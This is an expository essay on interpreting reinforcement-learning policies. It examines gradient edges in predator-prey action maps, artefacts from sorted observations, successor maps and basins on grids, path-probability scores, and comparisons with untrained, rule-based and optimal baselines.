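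*LexiCan* (2026) notes that sorting jumps only at ties, which form a set of measure zero, so a randomly placed probe has zero probability of landing on one. The arena is an exception because it is symmetric and its grid includes the line x = 0, where 41 of the 1,681 probes are exactly tied. The sorting program breaks these ties by a rule that may have nothing to do with the task, such as the order in which the predators were created. The x = 0 column therefore takes the colour of one side, and the bright band on the gradient map shifts slightly to the other.

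The encoding can also make learning harder. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) shows that discontinuous orderings can be poor choices for a learner. For lexicographic sorting, which compares the first coordinates and uses the others only to break ties, the worst cases are scenes where every point has the same first coordinate. For sorting by distance, the worst case would presumably be a prey equally far from all the predators.

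Some designs don't assign neighbours to slots. The controller in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) computes the same set of features for every neighbour and keeps the largest value of each feature, so the order makes no difference. This removes the jump from sorting, but a neighbour entering or leaving the sensing range can still cause a jump. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) keeps the orderings but uses several at once, with weights that change continuously as the points move. A transformer can process its inputs as an unordered collection, but its output can still depend on slot order. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that if a policy's learned identity or position codes belong to slots, moving an agent to a new slot changes how the network represents it.

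### The edge between two predators

Mi and colleagues used the spatial gradient magnitude to measure an edge in their pursuit task, where nothing in the reward refers to geometry. Predators gain 1 for touching a prey. Prey are penalized for being caught and for turning, and they lose 0.01 times their acceleration and, in the walled version, 0.1 for touching a wall. They get no reward for staying close to other prey.

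Mi and colleagues mapped the turn rate of a virtual prey in an arena with connected edges. The colours differ on the two sides of the predators' Voronoi boundary, and the contour lines bunch together along it. The gradient of the turn rate peaks at about 40 near the boundary and stays below 5 elsewhere, which they take as confirmation of a discontinuity there.

The gradient shows where the edge is, but it is computed from the same map in which the edge was already visible, so it isn't independent evidence of the edge. A single value of 40 is also not enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Mi and colleagues don't state the grid spacing, the gradient's units or the difference formula, and they don't report the peak gradient at a second grid spacing.

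An earlier study from the same group gives some idea of what a gradient of 40 could mean. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) limited turning to 0.5 radians per second in either direction, in an arena 2 metres wide. If the 2026 simulation has the same limits, the turn rate can differ by at most 1 radian per second between any two points. Central differences across a north–south boundary can then reach 40 only if the grid spacing is 0.0125 metres or less, or at least 160 intervals across the arena. If the map instead shows the network's output before scaling, on a range from −1 to +1, 80 intervals are enough. Both grids are plausible, and on either one a peak of exactly 40 could come from a pure jump between the extremes or from a slope of 40 spread over a slightly wider strip.

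The distinction may hardly matter for a prey's movements, though it matters more for explaining why the edge is there. At a gradient of 40 radians per second per metre, the turn rate covers its whole range in 2.5 centimetres. The fastest prey in the 2023 study moved at 0.5 metres per second with a time step of 0.1 seconds, so it could travel 5 centimetres in one step and skip the transition.

### Two explanations for one line

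According to Mi and colleagues, the discontinuity arises because prey on opposite sides of the boundary must turn in different directions to evade the predator. A north-facing prey just east of the arena's middle turns left, and one just west of it turns right.

Another possible cause is the published observation design, which lists predators nearest first. The two nearest predators are equally far away on the Voronoi boundary, so the first two predator slots swap when the prey crosses it. When the prey is at (0.01, 0) in the arena, the first slot contains (0.99, 0) and the second (−1.01, 0). At (−0.01, 0), the first contains (−0.99, 0) and the second (1.01, 0). Moving the prey 0.02 units therefore changes the first slot by almost 2. Everywhere along the boundary, the jump in the first slot equals the distance between the two predators.

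The prey's network consists of ordinary layers with ReLU, so its output can jump only where the observation jumps. If the output truly jumps at the boundary, the obvious candidate is the slot swap. This explanation is an inference from the design. Mi and colleagues don't discuss it, and nobody has reported testing it on their network.

Opposite turns alone don't require an abrupt change. Imagine a prey that responds smoothly to both predators. On the line between them, its turn rate when facing north is

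$$a(x) = 0.225\left[\frac{1}{(1-x)^2} - \frac{1}{(1+x)^2}\right]$$

This prey turns left at 0.8 radians per second at (0.5, 0) and right at 0.8 at (−0.5, 0), as in the earlier examples. Its turn rate changes gradually through zero midway between them, where the slope is only 0.9, compared with 3.7 at (0.5, 0). The gradient along the line between these points is therefore *lowest* at the Voronoi boundary. The authors' explanation accounts for the change of sign but not for sharp transitions.

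Both explanations can be right. An abrupt switch may serve the prey well, since a full turn back towards the middle from either side keeps it away from both predators. Sorting makes this behaviour easy to learn, because the network only has to turn away from whatever is in the first slot and doesn't need the large weights that a steep slope would require. The reward then shapes how the prey responds to its nearest predator, while the sorting fixes the line where the response switches. (An untrained network receives the same swapped slots, so it could show an edge in the same place.)

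Mi and colleagues' figures also suggest that a slot swap doesn't always produce a sharp transition. The real prey also swap slots along many lines across the map, yet the gradient stays below 5 away from the predators' boundary. At a spacing of 0.0125 metres, a central difference below 5 means a jump of less than 0.125 radians per second, an eighth of the full range. The network therefore seems to respond strongly to which predator comes first and only weakly to the order of the neighbouring prey. That fits their SHAP result, in which the nearest predator's position influenced turning most.

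Querying the network twice at the same position would measure how much of the edge comes from the swap. The investigator places the probe at (0, 0), where the predators tie exactly and either can be listed first, and builds the observation once with the eastern predator first and once with the western predator first. If the network returns +0.8 for one order and −0.8 for the other, the swap accounts for the whole jump. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the network has learned a steep slope, and the peak should level off on a finer grid.

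Adding a third predator at (0, −1) would give a further check. Along the diagonal from the centre to the north-east corner, the eastern predator is the nearest, and the other two are equally far away, so their slots swap when the prey crosses the diagonal. A prey that only flees its nearest predator has no reason to change its behaviour there. An edge along the diagonal would therefore suggest that the encoding causes it, and the two-query test could confirm this.

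### Other ways to find a decision boundary

A spatial gradient only considers changes that correspond to moving the agent. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for sensitivity in every direction of the input, using agents that play Atari games from images. For a state s, her method seeks the small change to the image that does most to make the agent's previous choice a bad one:

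$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\Big[\max_a Q(s+\epsilon w,\, a) - Q\big(s+\epsilon w,\, a^*(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here a*(s) is the best action in the original image, and ε is the size of the change. The bracket is zero while a*(s) is still the best action, and it grows as another action overtakes a*(s). In practice, Korkmaz approximates v with a gradient computed directly from the network. She then combines the gradients from all the states visited in ten episodes and extracts the direction they share most, which can be displayed as an image.

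The method uses only visited states, so it avoids impossible positions. But the direction it finds may be a faint pattern of pixels that no movement in the game could produce. The direction may also change from one set of episodes to another. Korkmaz measured how well the direction from one set accounted for the sensitivities in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two unmodified sets, the score was 0.99 in the game Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong.

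Gradients taken through the network miss the jumps that sorting causes, and this makes them useful for comparison. At a fixed order of slots, the chain rule gives the map's slope in the x direction as

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{own}}} - \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

where xⱼ is the relative x position of observed agent j. The sign is negative because moving the probe east shifts every other agent west relative to it. Just beside the Voronoi boundary this slope may be small, since the calculation never crosses the swap, while the difference between probes on the two sides is large. A wide gap between the two figures suggests that the edge comes from the encoding, but the investigator should compute the slope at several points close to the boundary, in case a narrow steep section lies between them.

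Another approach divides the state space into regions and describes the policy separately in each. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) does this by running a trained policy and assigning each visited state to the nearest reference state. Its algorithm fits a linear model to the actions in each region, splits a region where the model's error grows too large, and merges neighbours with similar models. These regions are also Voronoi cells, but around reference states rather than predators.

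In one test, an agent had to reach a corner of a unit square while avoiding a pit in the middle. The algorithm produced 13 regions, and the researchers write that the borders mark sudden differences in behaviour that they could also see in the original policy. In their published models, only some of the borders do. At about (0.28, 0.10), the models on the two sides give nearly identical actions, with horizontal components of −0.68 and −0.78 and the maximum downward component once clipped to the allowed range of ±1. At about (0.50, 0.23), just below the pit, the action changes from (−1, 0.23) to (−0.28, −1), so the agent goes from moving left and slightly up to moving mostly down.

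A region's border is therefore a place to check for a sharp transition, but it isn't evidence of one, because fitting a smooth but curved policy also takes several linear pieces. The pieces can also make a transition look sharper than it is. In a second test, on a version of the hill-climbing car task, Deproost and colleagues found a sharper boundary between pushing forwards and backwards in the fitted model than in the original network.

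The fitted models were also imperfect copies. In the square, their average return was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the original, and they sometimes entered the pit, so they were least reliable around an obstacle, where an exact boundary matters most. In the car task, the averages were almost equal. Both tests had only two state variables. The researchers warn that finding the nearest reference state becomes slower and less meaningful as variables are added, which would be a problem for the arena's twelve numbers.

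Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, looked for boundaries in the explanations of an agent's actions. They computed how much each of 16 image features contributed to the agent's decision in each state, then grouped the states by these contributions into as many clusters as there were actions. For every pair of clusters, they found a point on the border, traced it back to a state, and recorded the action the trained policy chose there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gave 36 pairs and therefore 36 boundary points. They then fitted decision trees and regressions to the results.

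Querying the policy corrects a weakness of the earlier version of the method, which inferred the action from the clusters alone. But a point midway between two clusters of explanations isn't necessarily a state where the policy is close to switching actions. If the policy outputs probabilities, an investigator could check whether its two most likely actions are nearly tied at that point. Placing the boundary on a map of the maze would be harder, because the fitted trees split on conditions such as whether feature 12 is below 14,173, and the features have no stated meaning in the game.

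## From a map to the paths an agent takes

An action map shows one decision at each position. Where the agent ends up depends on many decisions in a row, each taken from the position that the last one produced. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, write the path as the sum of all these small changes:

$$s_t = s_0 + \int_0^t \Big[\, g(s_l) + \sum_i h_i(s_l)\,\pi_i(s_l) \Big]\, dl$$

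Here g is the change that would happen without any action, for instance because the agent is already moving, and hᵢ is the effect of the action's i-th component. An action map shows only the policy π, so g and h can cause the agent to end up somewhere the map's arrows don't seem to lead.

Momentum is the simplest case. Suppose a prey that can move only along the x axis always pushes towards x = 0, so the arrows on its map point there from both sides. If the arrows are velocities of 1 unit per second, a prey that starts at x = 1 reaches x = 0 after one second and stays there. If they are accelerations of 1 unit per second squared, a prey that starts at rest at x = 1 reaches x = 0 after 1.4 seconds, moving at 1.4 units per second. It overshoots to x = −1, then keeps swinging between −1 and 1 unless drag slows it. In the full pursuit task of Mi and colleagues, the prey have drag, but their networks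 output an acceleration and a turn rate, not a velocity.

Other agents move too. If the eastern predator in the arena advances from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0), the line halfway between the predators shifts from x = 0 to x = −0.2. Before the advance, a north-facing prey at (−0.1, 0) would have turned right, away from the western predator. Afterward, it turns left because the eastern predator is nearer.

Small differences between runs can also grow. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that every deep reinforcement-learning method it tested produced chaotic motion in simulated walking and running tasks. Two runs that began 0.0001 units apart soon followed very different paths. Chaotic paths could still stay within a region of high reward, so it may be possible to predict the region an agent will stay in even when its route is unpredictable.

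### Lines that gather agents and lines that part them

A bright line on a gradient map marks a sudden change of action, but it doesn't show whether agents collect at the line or move away from it. Suppose an agent's velocity is −sign(x), which is +1 west of the line x = 0 and −1 east of it. Agents on both sides move toward the line, whereas a velocity of +sign(x) moves them away from it. The central difference at x = 0 is −1/h for the first policy and +1/h for the second, where h is the grid spacing. The gradient magnitude squares these values, which discards the sign, so both policies have the same peak.

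Two other policies also have this peak. In the table, each pair is a velocity to the east and to the north.

| Velocity just west of the line | Velocity just east of it | Gradient magnitude | What agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1/h | gather at the line |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1/h | move away from it |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 1/h | cross it and speed up |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 1/h | move along it in opposite directions |

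An investigator can distinguish these cases by checking the direction of movement on each side. In the arena, a north-facing prey just east of x = 0 turns left, back towards the line. A prey that had learned to approach its nearest predator would turn the other way everywhere but have an identical gradient map. The peak of about 40 that Mi and colleagues measured therefore can't show that prey gather at the Voronoi boundary. The direction of the turns is better evidence, though turning towards the line doesn't guarantee that a prey reaches it.

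Another way to tell the cases apart is to run the agents. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023), in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, released simulated vehicles from a grid of starting points in a moving current and let them steer towards a goal. They then measured how far neighbouring vehicles had separated. For two agents that start a distance d₀ apart and are d_T apart after time T, the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is

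$$\sigma = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d_T}{d_0}$$

In two dimensions, the calculation uses the direction in which neighbours separate most. With the velocity +sign(x), agents that start at −0.05 and 0.05 are 2.1 units apart after one second, so σ = ln 21, or about 3. With −sign(x), both agents reach the line x = 0 and the distance between them falls to zero. A map of σ is therefore bright only where neighbouring agents separate. Krishna and colleagues found that these bright lines divided the current into regions with similar costs of reaching the goal, and that a plot of the policy's arrows generally doesn't reveal them.

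Finding the lines where agents gather is harder, because the same calculation would have to run backwards in time, which is rarely possible with a learned policy. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) propose starting many agents at random positions and counting how many finish in each place. A peak in these counts away from the goal could be a trap, or a busy route where many agents happened to be when the simulation stopped. To tell which it is, Nasir and Zenati restart agents from the peak and measure how many reach the goal.

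Nasir and Zenati also treat a high σ around an obstacle as a sign of safety. That inference is weaker, because two neighbours separate both when they pass the obstacle on different sides and when only one of them crashes into it.

### Successor maps and basins

On a small grid, nobody has to estimate where agents gather. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, every cell has exactly one successor:

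$$f(s) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

Here T gives the next state after an action, and f is the *successor map*. An agent on a finite grid must eventually return to a cell it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same moves. The cells it keeps visiting form an *attractor*, either a single cell where the agent stays or a cycle of several cells. The attractor's *basin* is the set of starting cells from which the agent ends up there.

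Take a row of five cells with the goal in cell 5, where the agent stops.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | right | left | left | right | stop |
| Successor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

From cell 3 the agent goes to cell 2, then alternates between cells 1 and 2 forever. From cell 4 it goes straight to the goal. The cycle {1, 2} has the basin {1, 2, 3}, and the goal has the basin {4, 5}. The agent reaches the goal from one of the four starts outside it, a success rate of 25 per cent.

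The action changes between cells 1 and 2 and again between cells 3 and 4, and the total variation distance is 1 in both places. The arrows in cells 1 and 2 point toward each other and trap the agent, while those in cells 3 and 4 point apart, at the border between the two basins.

The number of arrows that point towards the goal is a poor predictor of success. Reversing the arrow in cell 3 raises success to 50 per cent. Reversing the one in cell 2 instead leaves success unchanged, because the cycle moves to {2, 3}. Reversing both raises success to 100 per cent. If the arrow in cell 4 then flips to the left, success drops to zero, although three of the four arrows still point towards the goal.

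When states are continuous, an investigator can estimate a basin by sampling starting states. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with 80,979 samples for controllers that stabilise a pendulum on a cart. The search started from conditions already known to work and moved outward. A controller trained on a model of the laboratory equipment succeeded from a much larger region than one trained on a simplified linear model. The state has four variables, and the plots show two at a time, so a successful start on a plot might fail with different values of the other two. The search concentrated on the outer limits of the region and assumed that the states inside were stable.

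### Twenty agents on an 8-by-8 grid

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, May 2026) computed successor maps for trained networks. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and any cell can be the goal. The network estimates a value from the agent's cell and the goal cell, and the agent moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimate. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

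Dash trained 20 networks with different random seeds and the same settings, for 500 episodes each, then tested every start with every goal. On average, the networks reached the goal within the 16 steps allowed in 44% of tests, ranging from 26% for the worst network to 67% for the best.

The successor maps show that a single network's success could depend heavily on where the goal was. One network reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start, but mostly failed to reach (4, 3), which is diagonally next to it, because most starts led into a cycle in the upper part of the grid. With the goal at (7, 3), no start succeeded.

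A false peak in the value map can produce such a cycle. An agent at the peak has to move unless a wall keeps it there, and from the next cell the peak may be the best neighbour, so the agent steps back. In Dash's averages, the share of cells in the goal's basin matches the success rate almost exactly once the goal cell is accounted for. So nearly all the agents that had not reached the goal after 16 steps were in another attractor's basin and would never have reached it.

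### Local goal support

Dash's simplest warning sign uses only the cells next to the goal. *Local goal support* is the share of these neighbours from which the agent steps into the goal:

$$\text{LGS}(g) = \frac{1}{|N(g)|}\sum_{s \in N(g)} \mathbf{1}\left[f_g(s) = g\right]$$

N(g) is the set of valid neighbours of goal g, and f_g is the successor map when g is the goal. If two of four neighbours lead into the goal, the support is 0.5.

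If the support is zero, no agent that starts elsewhere can reach the goal. Agents move only one cell at a time, so an agent that reached the goal would have to step into it from a neighbouring cell, and then the support would not be zero.

Zero support is a reliable warning but misses most failures. Dash counted a goal as failing if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starts. In the main setting, zero support identified only 17.1 per cent of the failing goals. Flagging every goal with support of 0.5 or less worked much better. Of the flagged goals, 92.1 per cent failed (the rule's *precision*), and the rule found 92.9 per cent of the failing goals (its *recall*).

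For comparison, about 52 per cent of goals failed, so flagging every goal would have had a precision of 0.52. On a 12-by-12 grid the rule's precision was 0.939, which is less impressive because about 78 per cent of goals failed there. Dash defends the threshold of 0.5 by how well it balances precision and recall on these same results, and did not fit it with an algorithm. A higher threshold gave a better balance on the larger grid.

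High support doesn't guarantee success. In the row of five cells, the goal's only neighbour, cell 4, leads into it, so the support is 1. But the agent fails from three of the four starts because it gets trapped in the cycle. In the main setting, Dash found 34 cases where the goal was away from the edge and all four neighbours led into it, yet the agent reached it from less than 75 per cent of starts. The average was 59 per cent. A version with walls and a narrow passage had 80 such cases.

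### Limits of the support rule

Support may predict failure so well partly because these agents choose moves by comparing the estimated values of neighbouring cells, leaving out the reward for stepping into the goal. Episodes end at the goal, so training, as Dash describes it, never directly corrects the network's estimate for the goal cell. An agent that included the reward in its comparison would probably step into a neighbouring goal much more often. Its remaining failures would come mainly from traps farther away, which local support can't detect.

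The proof also depends on the agent moving only between adjacent cells. A Racetrack car can reach the goal from several cells away, depending on its velocity. The proof still works if N(g) contains every state from which the agent could reach the goal in one action, but that set may be large. The rule also fails when a policy samples its actions, because a less likely action may sometimes lead into the goal even if the most likely one never does.

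The arena has far too many states to list and follow, and the prey's next state also depends on what the predators do. Dash acknowledges that continuous states and random policies would need approximations. On a 64-cell grid, the support rule saves little work, because one can easily compute all 64 successors and find the basins exactly.

### Paths when actions are random

A policy that samples its actions can take many paths from the same start. Mini and colleagues measured how strongly the maze-solving mouse favoured the direct path to each square. The *normalised path probability* is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along that path:

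$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The path has t steps, and aᵢ is the action that continues along it from square sᵢ. Taking the t-th root keeps distant squares from scoring lower just because their paths are longer. For example, a path on which every correct step has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 at any length.

Mini and colleagues coloured each square by its score, calculated from the mouse's usual starting position. This heatmap combines decisions along whole routes, unlike the arrow maps, which treat each square separately. Scores were higher near the path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner, which fits the mouse's tendency to go where the cheese had been in training.

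The researchers also used the score to measure how well they could steer the mouse by editing the network's activations. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and edited one or more of the channels that normally track the cheese's location. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited eleven. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit.

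These scores can make the mouse seem more reliable than it is. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path only 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. The average can also hide a single bad decision. If 19 steps of a 20-step path have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.88, but the mouse follows the whole path only 8 per cent of the time.

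A low score doesn't mean that the mouse will never arrive, because the calculation counts only the direct path. A mouse that moves forward 70 per cent of the time and otherwise stays put has a score of 0.7 and always gets there in the end. To find the probability of reaching goal g within k steps by any route, an investigator can work backwards:

$$H_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\, H_{k-1}(s'_a)$$

Here s′ₐ is the square that action a leads to. H is always 1 at the goal, and H₀ is 0 everywhere else. Suppose the agent in the row of five cells follows its arrow 90 per cent of the time and goes the other way 10 per cent. From cell 3, it has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent chance of reaching the goal in two steps. The normalised path probability is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. With unlimited time, the agent would escape the cycle by chance and reach the goal, which the deterministic version never does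 from cell 3.

### Do the prey gather at the boundary?

Mi and colleagues concluded from the action map that the prey's objective is to reach the predators' Voronoi boundary and move along it. To test this, they tracked the real prey and measured their distance from the boundary over time. As in the run they mapped, the predators hunted only between t = 100 and t = 150.

The distance settled near 0.05. It fluctuated while the predators were moving and recovered within 30 seconds after they stopped. The researchers repeated the test with four ratios of predator speed to prey speed. When the predators were twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed farther from the boundary and took longer to return.

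In another test, Mi and colleagues gave the prey a sudden push at t = 120. The trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and quickly returned to it. The researchers compared them with prey that followed three rule-based swarm models (Vicsek, Reynolds and Couzin). Those prey settled about 0.10 from the boundary, and the push sent all three groups farther than 0.15 from it.

The recoveries are good evidence that the boundary attracts the trained prey, because prey that merely happened to be near it would not return to it. The distance of 0.05 is also small for agents that move in discrete steps. If the simulation uses the same units and speeds as the group's 2023 study, the fastest prey travels about that far in one step.

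The comparison with the rule-based models is less informative. Researchers designed those models to explain how groups move together, and Mi and colleagues don't explain how the simulated prey in them responded to predators. We therefore can't tell whether the trained prey did better because they had learned something about the boundary or because the rule-based prey were poor at evasion.

The tests also don't show that the prey have the boundary as a goal. A prey that always moves away from its nearest predator will also tend to end up there, because it keeps moving away until another predator is just as close. The tracking supports the claim that the prey gather at the boundary, but neither the map nor the tracking establishes that they are trying to reach it.

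A stricter test would use the map to predict individual paths. The investigator would calculate the prey's path with the predators frozen in place, then run the real simulation from the same state. The gap between the two paths after 1, 10 and 50 steps would show how long the frozen scene remains a useful guide. Repeating the test with stationary predators in the simulation would show how much of the gap comes from their movement. In the stationary test, the investigator has to query the network again at every step, because the prey's heading and speed change as it moves and a single slice doesn't capture those changes.

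### Do displays of paths help people?

*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool that displays recorded paths of an agent driving through traffic on a grid. The tool marks *critical* situations, in which a crash will follow within a few steps unless the agent or other traffic changes velocity. A symbol on each cell shows how many critical situations occurred there and how close they were to a crash. Users can select a situation and replay the whole path, with arrows showing the car's velocity and acceleration.

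The study split 68 students into two groups of 34. One group used the full tool, while the other saw only the paths, without the overview, the velocities or the marked situations. In the first part, both groups had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for example as an avoidable accident or a near miss in which the agent prevented a crash. The group with the full tool did better on all but one of the questions analysed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With groups this size, if about half the answers to a question were correct, the groups would have to differ by about 24 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

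In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find one example of each type of situation and explain their choice. The group with the tool gave about 15 per cent more correct answers than the other group. It also explained 90.14 per cent of its correct answers accurately, which the researchers describe as a 22 per cent improvement. These results were significant at the 99 per cent level.

According to the paper's introduction, the tool improved users' ability to classify situations, but the evidence for this is weak. The study provides much better evidence that the tool helps people find and explain critical situations. The tool helps partly because it marks those situations and lets users filter them, which saves a lot of searching. Both groups could see the agent's paths, so the experiment doesn't show whether people understand an agent better from its paths or from a map of its individual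 decisions.

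## Comparing a map with baselines

A sharp line on a map may reflect something the network learned, or it may come from how the designers encoded the observation or from the network's structure. An investigator can test each explanation with a different *baseline map*, which is the same picture made from something other than the trained network.

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline map has the same feature |
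|---|---|
| The same network before training | The feature needs no training |
| A simple hand-written rule | The feature needs nothing more complicated than that rule |
| A known optimal policy | Doing the task well is enough to explain the feature |
| Networks trained from other random seeds | The feature isn't an accident of one training run |

### An edge without training

Suppose nobody has trained the prey in the arena. It faces north, the predators are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and its observation lists the nearest predator first. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network be a single weighted sum with arbitrary weights:

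$$a = 0.8\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$$

x₁ is the nearest predator's x-offset from the prey, and x₂ is the other predator's. When the prey is just left of the midline, at (−0.01, 0), the western predator is nearer, and the output is 0.8 × (−0.99) − 0.3 × 1.01, or about −1.1. When the prey is just right of the midline, at (0.01, 0), the eastern predator is nearer, and the output is 0.8 × 0.99 − 0.3 × (−1.01), or about +1.1.

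An edge at the predators' Voronoi boundary can therefore appear without training. The slot swap produces a jump of 2(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights, so the edge disappears only if the weights are equal. With probes 0.1 apart, the gradient is 10.5 at the midline and 0.5 everywhere else, a ratio of 21 to 1. Mi and colleagues measured a peak at least 8 times the gradient elsewhere. These ratios depend on the grid spacing, but the example shows that a high ratio isn't evidence of learning.

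Away from the boundary, an untrained map can look orderly too. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied networks of a common size, with two hidden layers of 256 units, that took the agent's state as input. Such networks choose similar actions in nearby states, so the untrained agents at first travelled in nearly straight lines. If an agent moves by exactly its action at each step, its distance from a straight path after t steps satisfies

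$$\left|(s_t - s_0) - ct\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta L t^2$$

where c is the first action, δ is the longest possible step, and L is the most the action can change per unit of distance. With δ = 0.05 and L = 0.04, the agent can stray no more than 0.1 from the line in ten steps. In the arena, the slot swap would interrupt this smoothness at the boundary. An untrained map would then have broad areas of similar colour with a sharp line between them, which is also roughly what one would expect from a well-trained prey.

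None of this proves that the edge on a trained map is an artefact. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* set off a similar dispute in neuroscience by reporting that image-recognition networks, including untrained ones, contain units that meet the usual criteria for place cells. A reviewer replied that the existence of such a control doesn't justify strong conclusions about the brain unless the researchers also show that real cells are quantitatively no better than the control. In the arena, too, the comparison has to cover the size and direction of the jump, because training may have made it larger or determined which way it goes.

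The direction in which the prey turns is a better clue to whether training shaped its behaviour. With weights of 0.8 and −0.3, the untrained prey happens to turn away from its nearest predator. Reversing the signs of both weights would make it turn towards that predator but leave the gradient map unchanged. Programs usually draw a network's initial output weights symmetrically around zero, so both directions are equally likely before training. If the prey turns away from its nearest predator with every trained network, training is probably responsible.

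Other parts of the map may be more informative than the midline. At (1.5, 0), the eastern predator is on the prey's left, so fleeing means turning right. The untrained prey's output there is +0.35, a left turn towards the predator.

### Flee the nearest predator

A hand-written rule shows how little a prey would need to know to produce the map. Let the turn rate depend only on the direction of the nearest predator:

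$$a = 0.8\,\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + y_1^2}}$$

For a north-facing prey, this means turning left when the nearest predator is on the right, and right when it is on the left. The table gives turn rates along y = 0 for this rule and for two untrained networks. One is the network above, and the other has an encoder that ignores order by adding the two x-offsets before multiplying by 0.8.

| x | Untrained, nearest first | Untrained, order ignored | Flee the nearest |
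|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.35 | +2.40 | +0.80 |
| −0.5 | −0.85 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| −0.1 | −1.05 | +0.16 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | +1.05 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.85 | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| 1.5 | +0.35 | −2.40 | −0.80 |

The rule and the untrained network with sorted inputs give similar numbers between the predators and can be told apart only in the outer rows. The output of the network that ignores order has no edge, because it changes by the same amount per unit of distance everywhere.

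Fleeing the nearest predator also leads prey to the boundary and can keep them moving along it. If the prey can turn instantly, it always travels directly away from its nearest predator. Just east of the midline at y = 1, it heads north-west, away from the eastern predator. As soon as it crosses the midline, the western predator is nearer and it heads north-east. The sideways movements cancel, and the prey zigzags north along the boundary at about 71 per cent of its speed. The rule produces this movement without using the boundary, which Mi and colleagues took to be the prey's objective.

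So a map with this edge, even together with paths that lead to it, doesn't show that the network represents a Voronoi diagram. The encoder has already compared the distances, so the network doesn't need to calculate where they are equal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of error as a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Its example is a study that can read a concept from a network's activity and then concludes that the network computes the concept. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.)

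Mi and colleagues wanted to explain how complicated group behaviour can arise from a simple reward, and the prey's reward has no term for grouping. If the prey nevertheless learned to flee the nearest predator, and if this brings them together, then that rule explains the grouping. The map was useful for revealing the rule, which nobody could have read from the weights. Mi and colleagues say that agents "implicitly" learn geometric structure, which could mean only that the prey learned this rule. This seems to be the best reading of their result, and a worthwhile one, but it is a claim about behaviour, not about a diagram inside the network.

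Whether the rule really describes the trained prey is a question of fit. An investigator can subtract the rule's map from the trained one and report how much of the variation the rule explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - a_i^{\text{rule}})^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

The sums run over all the probes, and ā is the mean turn rate on the trained map. If R² is 0.9, the rule doesn't account for a tenth of the variation. A map of the differences would show where they are concentrated. If they are concentrated near other prey, for example, the network has learned something about them that the rule leaves out.

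### When the best policy is known

An optimal policy helps to separate what the task demands from what a particular network does. In a small maze, an investigator can compute one with *value iteration*, which starts from arbitrary values and repeats the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'_a) \,\big]$$

until they stop changing. For the cheese-seeking mouse, the optimal map has arrows that follow the shortest route to the cheese from every square. Where the trained mouse's arrows lead to the top-right corner instead, the layout of the maze can't be the reason.

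Agreement is less informative. If the cheese is in the top-right corner, a mouse that wants cheese and one that only wants the corner both match the optimal map. There can also be several optimal policies. In an open grid with the goal three squares right and two squares up, going right and going up are equally good, so a different arrow isn't necessarily a mistake. A better comparison is the return the agent loses by taking its preferred action once and acting optimally afterwards:

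$$\ell(s) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))$$

V* and Q* are the values under optimal play, and the loss ℓ is zero for every optimal action.

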